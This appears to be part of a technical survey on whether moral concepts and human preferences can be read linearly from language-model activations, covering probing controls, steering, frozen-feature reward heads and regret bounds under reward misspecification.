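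1. Give each word a random label, and keep that label wherever the word occurs, in training and test data alike. Draw the random labels in the same proportions as the real ones.
2. Train a second probe, of the same kind and on the same activations, to predict the random labels.
3. Subtract its test score from the real probe's score. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

Random labels don't depend on what words mean, so a probe trained on them can succeed only by memorizing each word's label. If two probes both score 95% on their real tasks but 60% and 90% on their control tasks, their selectivity, the difference between real and control scores, is 35 points and 5 points respectively.

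Wang and colleagues apply this to linguistic concepts such as parts of speech, not to moral ones, but some moral datasets clearly need it. In *The Straight and Narrow*, Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write pairs of sentences around words from a dictionary of moral terms. In one pair, a visitor to an animal shelter expresses "compassion" by volunteering or "apathy" by ignoring the animals. Their probe for Llama-3.1 classified sentences into ten classes, a virtue and a vice for each of five foundations. At its best layer, it was right 65.6% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Unlike the moral-versus-neutral probes, this one has to distinguish good from bad. But each class has its own list of dictionary words, so a probe could do well by recognising those words, without using information about what anyone did.

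### The word-vector objection

Removing the telltale words still leaves clues in the words around them. A story about grief tends to mention funerals, tears and empty rooms even if it never uses the word "grief". Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much such associations can explain.

The test replaces the language model's activations with static word vectors. Each word has one fixed list of 300 numbers, which an algorithm computes from the words that appear near it in a large body of text, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". To represent a sentence, Barenholtz averaged the vectors of its words, which discards their order and involves no interpretation of the sentence as a whole.

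The averages still supported much of the decoding that other researchers had credited to models of the world or of inner states.

- For the latitude and longitude of places, they explained 50–59% of the variance, against about 87% for Llama-2-7B.
- For sentences about pain against matched controls, they ranked a random pain sentence above a random control 85–88% of the time. Language models managed 91–100%.
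- For stories about twelve emotions, whose writer had instructions never to name the emotion, they picked the right emotion 41–51% of the time, where a uniform guess gives 8.3%.

In a further test on comments people had written online, deleting every comment with an emotion word or a synonym lowered performance by only about one point. The absence of a keyword therefore proves little, which weakens the diary example from *BACH-V*.

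Barenholtz claims that successful decoding can't by itself show which kind of representation a model has. The paper doesn't conclude that language models contain only word associations. The language models did better than the static vectors on most tests, sometimes by a lot. For instance, the pain directions from every language model separated pain from intense positive experiences, while those from the static vectors did so only weakly.

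The paper doesn't test moral probes, so it is unknown how much of their success static vectors could match. They may match much of it, since Reblitz-Richardson's probes already worked at the first layer of OLMo-2, before the network had done much to combine words.

For someone building a reward model, the source of the signal matters only when a sentence's vocabulary doesn't predict the moral judgement. "The son killed the scammer" and "the scammer killed the son" contain the same words, so their average word vectors are identical, and any function of that average must give them the same moral score. A set of such pairs, labelled with human judgements, would show directly whether a moral probe uses more than vocabulary.

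### Adding a direction and removing it

A probe that passes all these tests may still read something that the model doesn't use. Tiwari and colleagues tested for this by removing component directions. An earlier test, which Wang and colleagues recount, deletes the probe's own direction and measures how the model's behaviour changes. If u is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1 and h is the activation, the edited activation is

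h′ = h − (u·h)u.

The probe now outputs zero on every input, since u·h′ = 0. If the model's moral answers change much more than after removing a random direction, the model was relying on the probe's direction. If they don't change, the model either didn't use the direction or had the same information elsewhere, so a negative result is harder to interpret.

The moral studies mostly do the reverse, adding a multiple of the direction to the activation and looking for a change in the output. Researchers call this steering. When Hu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1 towards virtue, GPT-5 judged over 85% of its continuations virtuous. Steering the other way brought the share below 20%. Such results show that a direction can change the model's output, but not that the model depended on it beforehand, because a large enough push may give the activations values they never normally take.

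In *BACH-V*, steering changed how models judged concrete events and decisions but not how they judged abstract descriptions of values. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors. They also note that the models already rated almost every abstract passage as clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant, which left little room for steering to change the ratings. They had removed such clear-cut cases from the concrete tests. The second explanation is simpler and seems more likely.

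### Why a failed linear probe doesn't show absence

The blunt-and-gentle example showed that two features can determine a judgement that no weighted sum of them recovers. Something similar happens with a single feature when a middle amount is best. Suppose a feature measures how warm a response is, from −1 for cold to +1 for gushing, and people prefer 0. Any linear score gives the response at 0 the average of the scores at −1 and +1, so it can't score higher than both. If the network also computes the square of warmth, a head can score 0 highest by putting a negative weight on the square. This case is realistic, since much ordinary moral advice recommends a middle course.

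Some concepts also need more than one dimension. Besides the circle for days of the week, Lee and colleagues list spirals for numbers in two-digit addition and, in an older type of network, concentric rings for a word's position in the text. A linear probe can make some distinctions within such a shape but not others. On the circle, a straight line can separate Wednesday from the other six days, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four. A researcher who tested only for the second distinction might conclude that the model doesn't represent days.

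The natural next step is a non-linear probe, such as a small network with one hidden layer, which can find information in the activations that is not linearly decodable. It can also memorise more easily than a linear probe, so a control task is even more important.

The researcher may also have looked at the wrong layer. The *BACH-V* probes worked best around layer 25 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and layer 8 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B, whereas Yu and colleagues found the clearest separation in Llama's last four layers. The difference may come from the method, since *BACH-V* scores every word while Yu and colleagues read only the final token. Either way, a reward head on the last layer could miss something that a probe reads easily from an earlier one.

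When Yu and colleagues steered Llama with its authority direction, the model's answers to a moral questionnaire hardly changed. They then split the activations into thousands of component directions and steered with the ten most closely aligned with authority. The response was nearly six times as strong. This ratio is rough because the two methods scale their steering differently, but the first result alone would have suggested that Llama barely represented authority.

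### Conflicts between values

Recognising that a situation involves care is much easier than deciding what to do when care conflicts with authority. In one of Reblitz-Richardson's dilemmas, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would leave the patient in agony for hours longer. The study used 20 dilemmas for each of the 15 pairs of moral foundations, and probes distinguished them from neutral sentences with an average peak accuracy of 94.2%.

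Reblitz-Richardson then tested whether a dilemma's direction is a combination of the directions for the two foundations in conflict, and found that it is only slightly. The plane containing the two foundation directions accounted for about 12% of the squared length of the dilemma direction, against 4% for planes from unrelated foundations. Using all six foundation directions accounted for little more than using the two in conflict. Reblitz-Richardson infers that the model represents the moral tension rather than a verdict. But the labels recorded only whether a text was a dilemma, not whether the character acted rightly, so the probes were not trained to detect a verdict. Some of the unexplained 88% probably reflects style, since the dilemmas read like stories and the foundation sentences don't.

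Hu and colleagues discuss a harder example, in which a scammer steals an elderly woman's life savings and her son kills him in revenge. The killing may score high on loyalty and very low on care. They found that adding a fixed mixture of all five virtue directions brought only limited improvement in how the model handled harmful requests. Letting the weights depend on the input worked better. Their method adds each virtue direction only when the probe gives the corresponding vice a probability above 0.2, and in proportion to the excess, so the rule isn't linear in the features. The experiment tested refusals rather than moral rankings, so it is only weak evidence that fixed weights are too rigid for conflicts between virtues.

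The *GYROval* items come closest to a test of decisions under conflict, since both options are defensible and the researchers favoured items on which models disagreed. A linear probe could often predict the model's choice on these items. No people answered them, so it is unknown whether the probe could predict a person's choice. The models' choices also depended on the role the scenario assigned. Across a wider panel of twenty models, models chose the emancipative or secular option 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour and 57% of the time when acting as an agent.

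### Across languages

If a moral direction reflects a concept rather than the vocabulary of one language, a probe trained in English should work in Chinese, and vice versa. Hu and colleagues tested both. Probes for some vices of degradation transferred well both ways. For care, probes trained on Chinese did about 28 percentage points better on English than English probes did on Chinese. For the virtue of sanctity, English probes did about 30 points better on Chinese than Chinese probes did on English. Probes for cheating transferred poorly both ways.

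Hu and colleagues explain the gaps culturally. The Confucian idea of *ren*, for example, includes obligations that go beyond the English notion of care, so a Chinese probe may cover the English concept but not the reverse. The gaps could also arise because the two datasets came from different moral dictionaries, or because Llama has probably seen far less Chinese than English. Separating these explanations would require describing the same situations in both languages and collecting judgements from people in both cultures. Whichever explanation is right, a developer can't trust a θ learned from one language's labels in another language without testing it there.

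### From categories to a ranking

These studies show that broad moral categories can be decoded linearly from the activations of several language models, including base models trained without preference data. Matched controls show that at least some of this signal is specific to particular values. It is still unclear how much of the signal goes beyond word associations.

Linear realizability requires much more, because the same θ must also correctly rank pairs in which one response is kinder and the other fairer. Perfect probes for all six foundations would give six scores per action, but they would not determine how much loyalty should offset a given amount of harm, or whether that rate should be the same in every situation. None of these studies has shown that a linear function can recover a complete ranking of actions. The closest result, from Freire and colleagues, covers only pleasantness,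 with about a quarter of the pairs ranked incorrectly. Heads trained directly on people's choices between responses have the harder task, because those choices already reflect the trade-offs.

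## Can a linear head on frozen features predict what people prefer?

The most direct test of linear realizability is to freeze a pretrained model, fit a linear head on its features and count how often the head picks the response that people preferred. In recent tests, such heads got about 55–75% of pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing. The theorems assume that the true reward equals θ·φ exactly. Even the true reward would mispredict some pairs, because people make mistakes and disagree, so an accuracy of 70% doesn't by itself show that the features are inadequate.

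### A reward head trained on altered captions

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough of these tests in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. They scored each response in three steps using Qwen3-VL, a family of open models that take both images and text as input.

1. Run the image, the question and the response through the frozen network, and take the hidden states at one chosen layer.
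2. Average those states over the tokens of the response. The average is φ.
3. Compute θ·φ. In the version with 2 billion parameters (2B), θ has 2,048 entries, and training changes nothing else.

The training pairs contain no human preferences. Most pairs consist of a caption from the web and a damaged copy of it. Some copies change a detail, such as turning a red fence blue, while others shuffle the sentences or take their ending from another caption. A few pairs instead use a caption that belongs to a different image. The Bradley-Terry loss pushes the original caption's score above the alternative's. A single processor core can produce 22,000 such pairs in ten seconds. Li and colleagues used human labels only to choose the layer, which they did on the Multimodal RewardBench benchmark.

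They then compared the largest head, on the 32B model, with OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each picked the better response.

| Test | Linear head (32B) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 72.4 | 65.8 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 73.3 | 72.8 |
| – general correctness | 72.6 | 62.6 |
| – general preference | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| MMRB2, average of four tasks | 59.9 | 59.7 |

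The 6.6-point lead on VL-RewardBench is 3.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But 749 of that benchmark's 1,247 pairs test for hallucination, meaning claims about things that aren't in the image, and training on damaged captions teaches exactly that skill. The head got 81.0% of the hallucination pairs right and only 47.5% of the 181 general ones. Similarly, on Multimodal RewardBench, the head leads GPT-4o by 10 points on correctness but trails it by 5 on preference, so it seems to be better at spotting errors than at predicting what people like.

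GPT-4o is also a weak baseline by now, and Li and colleagues consider the backbone itself a stronger one. When they had the same 32B model write a verdict on each pair in MMRB2, it scored 64.6%, 4.7 points above the head. The comparison somewhat favors the written verdicts, because the head needs only one pass per response and never compares the two responses directly. Still, the frozen network can evidently produce more information about which response is better than this head extracts.

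### The best layer is never the last

In Qwen3-VL, the best layer to read features from was four layers below the last layer in the 2B model, six below in the 4B model, and twelve below in the 8B and 32B models. In the 4B model, using the best layer instead of the last one raised accuracy from 57.5% to 63.3%. These figures are averages over five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, excluding visual question answering and a safety category in which response length distorts the scores.

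The 5.8-point gain may be an overestimate, because Li and colleagues chose the layer using the same benchmark. On VL-RewardBench, which they did not use to choose the layer, the same change gained 2.1 points. With GLM-4.1V-9B, a model from another family, reading twelve layers below the top gained 6.4 points on Multimodal RewardBench and 0.4 on VL-RewardBench. An intermediate layer was better in each case, but the size of the benefit depends on the benchmark.

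One plausible reason is that the last layer directly feeds next-token prediction, so it may drop information about the response as a whole. Averaging features over the response's tokens also helped, beating the final token's features alone by 7.5 points in the one full run that compared them.

Theorists usually take φ to be the network without its last layer, read at the final token, but both the layer and the token are weaker choices. Using labelled data to choose a layer also departs from the assumption that φ is fixed in advance, though this barely loosens the error bound. Replacing δ with δ/64 is enough to make the bound hold at all 64 layers of the 32B model at once, and it adds only about 4 to a term already in the thousands. More importantly, linear realizability is a claim about one layer and one way of pooling tokens.

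### Does fine-tuning do better?

If frozen features lack something that people care about, training the whole network on the same comparisons should help. Li and colleagues tested this on the 2B model with 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a curated dataset labelled with AI feedback. Unfreezing the language model raised the score on Multimodal RewardBench from 57.7% to 68.6%. The next table uses the five categories from above and the 921 pairs in VL-RewardBench that don't overlap with RLAIF-V.

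| Training pairs (15,000) | Trained part | Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | VL-RewardBench, no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | linear head | 54.4 | 67.2 |
| RLAIF-V | whole language model | 61.3 | 72.7 |
| Captions with one changed word or phrase | linear head | 57.4 | 74.7 |

The third row suggests that the frozen features are more adequate than the first two rows imply. Its head is also linear and reads the same features, but it was trained on different pairs. It recovers 3 of the 7 points on the first benchmark (another mix of altered captions recovers 4) and does about as well as the fine-tuned model on the second. A better θ was therefore available, and training on the RLAIF-V pairs did not find it. At most the remaining 3 or 4 points on the first benchmark are evidence of missing features. Each figure comes from a single run, and the captions are more than twice as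 long as the RLAIF-V responses, so the heads trained on them also had more text to learn from.

For text, *Reusing Embeddings* compared frozen and trained versions of the same base model, Gemma-2B. The frozen versions stored one vector per response and fitted a small neural network or a set of decision trees to these vectors. The paper took its labels from an existing reward model that stood in for people, and added noise so that between 5% and 45% of the labels were wrong.

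On prompts about harmlessness, the heads on stored vectors matched the fine-tuned models. On prompts about helpfulness they fell behind, and fine-tuning benefited more from additional and more accurate labels. When labels were scarce or very noisy, the heads did as well as fine-tuning or better. This fits the earlier theory, in which more comparisons reduce the error in the weights but can't add information missing from the features. Since these heads aren't linear, linearity alone can't explain the shortfall on helpfulness. Either the stored vectors lack some of the necessary information, or they contain it and the heads needed more data to extract it.

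*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) reports that a linear reward model on frozen features picked the preferred response in 66% of pairs from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 62% for a fully fine-tuned GPT-2. By default, the linear model uses vectors from bge-large-en-v1.5, a 2023 encoder designed to represent the meaning of whole texts, while GPT-2 is a 2019 model designed to continue them. The comparison therefore shows that better features can outweigh fine-tuning. *Reusing Embeddings* suggests that fine-tuning the better model could still help, since its heads on Gemma-2B vectors always beat a fine-tuned GPT-2 but didn't always beat a fine-tuned Gemma-2B.

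### Pretraining on a different goal

Some contrary evidence comes from POLAR, a reward model that Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. They took a pretrained language model and trained it further to tell whether two responses to a prompt came from the same source, using text from 184 other models and model checkpoints. They then fine-tuned it on 150,000 examples that people had ranked.

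In the test, POLAR receives the response that people ranked first as a reference and has to choose between the second- and third-ranked ones. The 1.8B version averaged 66.3% when trained without human rankings and 74.0% when trained with them. Choosing the response whose off-the-shelf OpenAI embedding is closer to the reference gives 65.5%, so training on nearly a trillion tokens without rankings added only 0.8 points. Dou and colleagues conclude that the model trained without rankings "fails to achieve meaningful performance". That is a little harsh for a score 16 points above guessing, but the test is also made easier by the reference, which already shows the model a response people preferred.

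POLAR's fine-tuning changed the whole network, so it did not test a linear head on frozen features. Its 7.7-point gain could come from new features or from better use of the old ones. POLAR does show that broad training on how responses differ doesn't determine which differences people like. Someone still has to specify which differences count as better. In Li and colleagues' work, the damaged captions did this for accuracy but less well for preference.

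### How many features does a preference need?

A hidden state with 2,048 entries gives a linear head 2,048 weights to learn, and by the earlier bound the error grows like √(d/n). Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, ask what changes if only a few of the entries matter. They keep the assumption that reward is linear in a fixed φ, and add that at most k entries of θ* are non-zero. The best achievable squared error, in the same Σ-norm as before, then has the order

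k·log(d/k) / n

instead of d/n. The logarithm is the price of not knowing which k entries matter. With d = 2,048 and k = 100, k·log(d/k) is about 300, so the learner needs roughly a seventh as many comparisons, if the constants are similar.

The estimator that reaches this rate searches through every possible set of k entries, which is computationally infeasible at this size. The practical substitute adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which drives many of them to exactly zero. In general, its squared error shrinks only like √(k·log d / n). It comes close to the best rate if the comparisons also vary by some minimum amount in every direction that concentrates on a few features. This is another coverage condition, and a language model's features may well violate it. If two features nearly always rise and fall together, we can't tell from the comparisons which one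 should get the weight.

Sparsity is also a stronger assumption about the pretrained features than linearity. If we rotate the feature vectors so that each new feature is a mixture of the old ones, a linear reward stays linear, but a θ* with 100 non-zero entries will usually become one with 2,048. Sparse preference learning therefore assumes that the reward depends on only a small fraction of the individual entries of the hidden state, and there is no obvious reason to expect this from next-token prediction.

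In experiments on frozen features from Llama-3.2-1B, the penalty still improved accuracy by at least 3% on two datasets, one of machine-written responses and one of human-written text. The heads used 4.2–4.5% of the hidden state's entries (about 90) after 800 comparisons and 7.2–7.5% (about 150) after 3,200. The count rises partly because Yao and colleagues weaken the penalty as data accumulate, so it doesn't estimate how many features human preference depends on. But at these sample sizes, a head that ignores more than 90% of the hidden state can predict better than one that uses all of it.

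They also fine-tuned all of Llama-3.2-1B, which reached 66.8% accuracy on the machine-written dataset, or 67.7% with the penalty on its last layer. The paper shows the frozen heads' accuracy only as curves plotted against sample size, so it gives no exact figure for the accuracy lost by freezing the model.

### Equal scores, different rewards

Two heads can score about the same on a benchmark and still rank responses differently. Li and colleagues ranked their altered captions by how much the change lowered the score from CLIP, an older model that measures how well a text fits an image. They trained one head on the quarter of the pairs with the largest drops and another on the quarter with the smallest. On the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, the large-drop head scored 59.7% and the small-drop head 60.3%. On VL-RewardBench, they scored 72.0% and 78.4% on the hallucination pairs,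 and 63.4% and 56.8% on the reasoning pairs. If we treat the scores as independent, the 6.4-point difference on hallucination is almost three standard errors. The reasoning difference comes from fewer pairs and is less than two standard errors.

Such ties are possible because a benchmark score contains very little information about θ. The score is just the fraction of pairs for which θ·(φ(better) − φ(worse)) is positive, so two heads can get the same score while being right on different pairs.

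The training pairs determine which of the many possible heads training produces. Li and colleagues derive a formula for the case in which training adds a fixed penalty on the squared length of θ. The best θ then points along a weighted average of the differences between the good and bad responses' feature vectors, so its direction depends on the pairs. Each pair's weight is the probability the head still gives to the wrong order. Li and colleagues trained their own heads with an optimiser that doesn't follow this formula exactly, so the formula explains the pattern but doesn't predict the numbers.

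Response length is a cleaner example. About two-thirds of the altered captions are exactly as long as their originals, and such pairs give no information about the weight on length (see the discussion of the Σ-norm). The same recipe produced a 2B head that rated short responses higher and an 8B head that rated long ones higher. On the safety pairs in Multimodal RewardBench, where the right answer is usually the shorter one, the 2B head scored 99.8% and the 8B head 18.7%. The 2B head's high score alone is therefore not good evidence that it can judge safety.

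Fully trained reward models behave similarly. The 1.8B and 7B versions of POLAR predict human rankings about equally well. Dou and colleagues trained a Llama-3.1-8B assistant with each, and it averaged 52.7% on 20 benchmarks with the smaller reward model and 56.3% with the larger.

### Picking the best of the assistant's own answers

Developers need a reward model to judge their own assistant's responses, which may differ a lot from the responses in a benchmark. A simple way to use one is best-of-N selection, where the assistant writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This is a mild form of optimisation, so it offers a first test of whether the reward model's scores stay accurate when responses are selected for high scores.

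Li and colleagues had Qwen3-VL models of two sizes write 16 captions per image, using two sets of prompts, and measured how often the chosen caption mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. The models' default captions did so 35–40% of the time. Selecting captions with the 8B head didn't help, as the rate was 38–41%. Perfect selection would have lowered it to 6–9%.

Yet when Li and colleagues inserted one error into a copy of a caption, every head they tried ranked the original above the copy at least 93% of the time. Detecting an inserted error is apparently a different skill from picking the most accurate of 16 unaltered captions.

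They then changed only the training pairs. Automatic checks marked the assistant's own responses as right or wrong, checking captions against known objects and answers to questions against known answers. This produced 3,462 pairs, each with a right and a wrong response to the same prompt. When the retrained 2B head chose the captions, 29–34% mentioned an absent object, on average 5.1 points fewer than without selection. A head trained without pairs from the second set of prompts still reduced the rate there by 4.1 points. But retraining lowered accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 67.9% to 61.5%, so a developer who chose heads by benchmark score would have rejected the more useful one.

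The same check supplied the training labels and the final measure, so the result shows only that the captions mentioned fewer absent objects, not that they were better in general. The result also depends on what the assistant's own text is compared with. Li and colleagues trained another head to prefer a person's caption to the model's caption for the same image. That head scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance, and picked captions with more faults than a random choice would. It had learned to recognise human authorship, which doesn't help when a model wrote both responses.

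This is a coverage problem in the sense of the earlier theorems. The assistant's real errors vary along different feature directions than other models' errors and artificial errors do. With the frozen features and linear form unchanged, the head's usefulness depended on whether the comparisons covered the directions in which the assistant goes wrong.

### What an accuracy of 70% can mean

Suppose a head agrees with 70% of human choices. There are at least three explanations, and each can produce that number alone.

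- People may make slips. Everyone would agree on reflection, but each judgement has a 30% chance of being wrong. A perfect reward model then scores 70%.
- People may really disagree. In every pair, 70% of them prefer one response and 30% the other. The best a single score can do is side with the majority, which also gives 70%.
- Features may be missing. People agree and never slip, but the features settle only 40% of the pairs. The head gets those right and guesses on the rest, for 40% + 30% = 70%.

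The Bradley-Terry model doesn't distinguish slips from disagreement, but asking people again can separate all three explanations, as the next table shows.

| Explanation | Same person gives the same answer again | Another person gives the same answer | Accuracy with complete features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 58% | 58% | 70% |
| Disagreement | 100% | 58% | 70% |
| Missing features | 100% | 100% | 100% |

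(The 58% is the chance that two independent judgements match, 0.7² + 0.3².)

Real datasets mix all three, and the head may also have learned poor weights, as with RLAIF-V. But a higher score from another model on the same labels limits how much of the head's error slips and disagreement can explain. On held-out pairs from RLAIF-V, the frozen 2B head scored 55.1% and the fine-tuned model 63.7%, so label noise can't account for those 8.6 points.

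Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, make a similar comparison for human choices. They fine-tuned ten language models on Anthropic's preference data, and none got above 0.74 on ROC-AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. They then gave the scoring head four extra inputs: the response's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how similar it was to the prompt. The best model reached 0.84. All four inputs can be computed from text the models already had, so some of what looked like noise in the labels was predictable from information the original heads weren't extracting. Predicting the labels better doesn't necessarily mean capturing values better, though, since annotators may reward length for its own sake.

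A fuller diagnosis would need several judgements per pair, with some people judging the same pair twice. Three models would be trained on those pairs from one backbone: a linear head, a non-linear head on the same frozen vectors, and a fine-tuned copy. Scoring all three against the majority's answer removes most of the judges' occasional mistakes. If the non-linear head beats the linear one, the information is present but not linearly decodable. If only the fine-tuned copy does well, the frozen vectors probably lack the information, or encode it in a form too complex to learn from the available data. Repeating this with more training pairs would show whether the gaps close, as they should if poorly estimated weights cause them. None of these studies did all of this. Li and colleagues compared a linear head with fine-tuning but trained both on AI feedback, and *Reusing Embeddings* controlled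 the noise precisely but only by replacing people with a reward model.

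## What does a guarantee lose when the features cannot express the true reward?

The theorems described earlier assume that some weighted sum of the features equals the true reward exactly. Nobody expects this of a real hidden state, so it matters how quickly the guarantee weakens as the best weighted sum gets further from the true reward. For a single prompt, an error that is small everywhere weakens the guarantee only slightly, provided the learned weights are close to the best ones. With imperfect features, the learned weights may not get that close even with unlimited data.

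### The cost of a small error everywhere

Suppose some weight vector θ° comes within ε of the true reward r* on every prompt and response:

|r*(x, y) − θ°·φ(x, y)| ≤ ε.

A developer fits weights θ̂ and uses a greedy policy, which always gives the response with the highest learned score. For one prompt, let y* be the best response and ŷ the policy's choice. Let E be the largest error that wrong weights cause in any response's score, which is the maximum of |(θ̂ − θ°)·φ| over all responses. The bound on regret takes three steps.

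1. Replacing r* with θ°·φ changes each of the two rewards by at most ε. So r*(y*) − r*(ŷ) ≤ θ°·φ(y*) − θ°·φ(ŷ) + 2ε.
2. Replacing θ° with θ̂ changes each of the two scores by at most E. So r*(y*) − r*(ŷ) ≤ θ̂·φ(y*) − θ̂·φ(ŷ) + 2ε + 2E.
3. The policy chose ŷ because its learned score is at least as high as that of y*, so θ̂·φ(y*) − θ̂·φ(ŷ) is zero or negative.

The regret is therefore at most 2ε + 2E. More comparisons can reduce E, but they can't change ε, which depends only on the features and the true reward. If ε is 0.1, the bound never falls below 0.2. The loss can be that large. If two responses have identical features but true rewards of 0.1 and −0.1, every head gives them the same score, so the policy may pick the worse one. But 0.2 is a small loss, since under the Bradley-Terry model people would choose the worse response 45% of the time.

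*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound of this kind for RLHF with linear reward models. The bound has the same 2ε, an estimation term that shrinks like √(d/n), and a term for the KL penalty. The setting treats each prompt separately, so it fits a language model that answers one question at a time.

A developer can't easily determine ε, because it is a maximum over every possible response, including strings no annotator has seen. Held-out comparisons only measure average error on the kinds of response that someone sampled.

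### When candour is welcome only on request

To see what training does when ε is large, suppose a candid response is worth +1 if the user asked for candour and −1 if not, while staying silent is worth −1 if the user asked and +1 if not. Separate features record whether the user asked and whether the response is candid. The earlier case of blunt and gentle responses has the same structure, but here we can calculate which weights the head learns.

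As before, the request cancels within each prompt, so the head learns a single weight w, on "candid". It predicts that people choose the candid response with probability σ(w), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the Bradley-Terry formula. The true gap is 2 when the user asked and −2 otherwise. If users asked in 80% of the training prompts, the candid response wins with probability

0.8·σ(2) + 0.2·σ(−2) ≈ 0.8·0.88 + 0.2·0.12 ≈ 0.73.

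Maximum likelihood sets w to match this rate, so σ(w) ≈ 0.73 and w ≈ 0.99. The head then scores candour higher on every prompt, which is wrong on the 20% of prompts where nobody asked. A million more comparisons would only make the estimate of w more precise.

Each wrong choice lowers the reward by 2, so the policy's average reward per prompt is 0.6 out of a possible 1. If the mix of users later reverses, so that only 20% ask for candour, the same head is wrong on 80% of prompts and its average reward falls to −0.6, while tossing a coin would average 0.

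The bound allows for this. The two liked cases have a total reward of 2 and the two disliked cases a total of −2, but any weighted sum of the two features gives both pairs the same total. Some case must therefore be off by at least 1, so ε = 1, and the policy loses exactly 2ε on each prompt it gets wrong.

The usual checks wouldn't reveal the problem. The head correctly predicts that people choose candour 73% of the time. The response it scores higher also matches 73% of individual choices, which is normal for a head on frozen features. The true reward would match 88%, but a developer doesn't have the true reward to compare against. Only splitting the results by whether the user asked would show that the head is usually right on one group and usually wrong on the other.

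As before, adding the product of the two features (each coded as +1 or −1) fixes the head. With a weight of 1 on the product, it predicts 88% for candour when the user asked and 12% when they didn't. The mix of prompts also no longer matters, because training on 80% or 20% "asked" prompts gives the same weights.

### The best fit to the comparisons

The two-feature head ended up with a compromise because maximum likelihood looks for the closest match to the training comparisons. Let pᵢ be the true probability that people prefer the first response in pair i, let qᵢ be the head's prediction, and let nᵢ be the number of times the pair appears. With unlimited data, training minimises

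Σᵢ nᵢ·[pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) log((1 − pᵢ)/(1 − qᵢ))].

The expression in brackets is the KL divergence between two coin flips, which is zero only when qᵢ = pᵢ. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* finds this weighted fit for DPO, and it also holds for a reward head because the loss is the same. If the reward is linear in the features, every bracket can be zero at once, and the counts nᵢ don't affect the answer. Otherwise, the counts determine which errors the head makes.

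For a linear head, setting the derivative to zero gives Σᵢ nᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ)zᵢ = 0, where zᵢ is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. Overestimates and underestimates must therefore cancel along every feature. This is why the candour head gets the overall rate right but both groups wrong.

The best fit does not always lead to the best policy these features allow. It does in the candour example, for the training mix, but the DPO paper has an example where it doesn't. Three responses A, B and C have true rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a single feature has the values 1, −1 and 0 for these responses. Any negative weight ranks B first, which is correct, and any positive weight ranks A first.

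| Comparison | True gap | Gap with weight w | Weight that fits exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | 1 | w | 1 |
| B against A | 1 | −2w | −0.5 |
| B against C | 2 | −w | −2 |

The fitted weight always lies between −2 and 1. If the two kinds of comparison that involve B are equally common, the weight turns positive once comparisons of A with C exceed about 65% of the data. The greedy policy then chooses A, however much data there is. Some weight on these features would select the best response, but training didn't find one.

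DPO behaves the same way. For example, the base policy might give each response a probability of one third, with a KL penalty of strength 1 and nearly all comparisons between A and C. Training then cuts the probability of B, the best response, from 33% to 9% and raises that of A to 67%. The average reward falls from 2 to 1.85. The base policy covers all three responses equally, so its coverage doesn't explain the drop.

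The paper's fix, AuxDPO, adds a free correction δ to the implicit reward of each training response. It penalises corrections that would change which policy is best within the class, so δ can account only for the part of the reward that doesn't affect which policy is best. In the example, permitted corrections add the same amount to A and B and any amount to C. Only w = −0.5 is then consistent with the true rewards, whatever the counts, as long as the comparisons connect all three responses.

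AuxDPO also helped in practice. After training on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39.3% of MMLU-Pro knowledge questions correctly with AuxDPO and 27.1% with ordinary DPO, up from 25.4% before training. But AuxDPO only finds the best policy in the policy class. If every policy in the class favours candour either for everyone or for no one, the best one is still wrong on 20% of prompts.

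Changing the training method can help when the reward model and the policy have different limits. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF with DPO given unlimited data. RLHF does at least as well as DPO if the reward class contains the true reward but the policy class lacks the best policy, while DPO does at least as well as RLHF if only the policy class is adequate. If the two classes can express exactly the same rewards, the methods produce equally good policies.

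A linear head on frozen features, paired with a fully trainable assistant, resembles the case that favours DPO. Shi and colleagues tested a similar setup with GPT-2 Large. They froze all of the reward model except its last block and head, and used an existing reward model as the true reward. An online version of DPO beat RLHF. When they instead gave RLHF the true reward and froze the first half of the policy's blocks, RLHF did better. These results match the theory, though the experiments were small and used an old model.

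DPO also has a harder function to learn, which limits how far this helps. A reward model only has to score finished responses, whereas a DPO policy has to represent how each token changes the prospects for the rest of the response, which depends on the base model as well as the reward. Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is therefore more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size.

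### Unlimited data, wrong weights

In the bound 2ε + 2E, the term E may stay large even with unlimited data. It measures the distance from θ°, but training approaches the best fit to the comparisons, which can be far from θ°. The estimation term in the theorem by Nika and colleagues is sampling error, so it does disappear with enough data.

Suppose one feature measures how detailed a response is. Three responses have detail 0, 0.1 and 1, and true rewards 0.1, 0 and 1. A weight of 1 predicts all three rewards to within 0.1, so the approximation error ε is 0.1. Suppose the developer only compares the first two responses. People prefer the less detailed one by 0.1, and the weight that fits this exactly is −1. The greedy policy then picks the response with no detail and loses 0.9, although 2ε is only 0.2. The loss is this large because the head extrapolated from two similar responses to a very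 different one.

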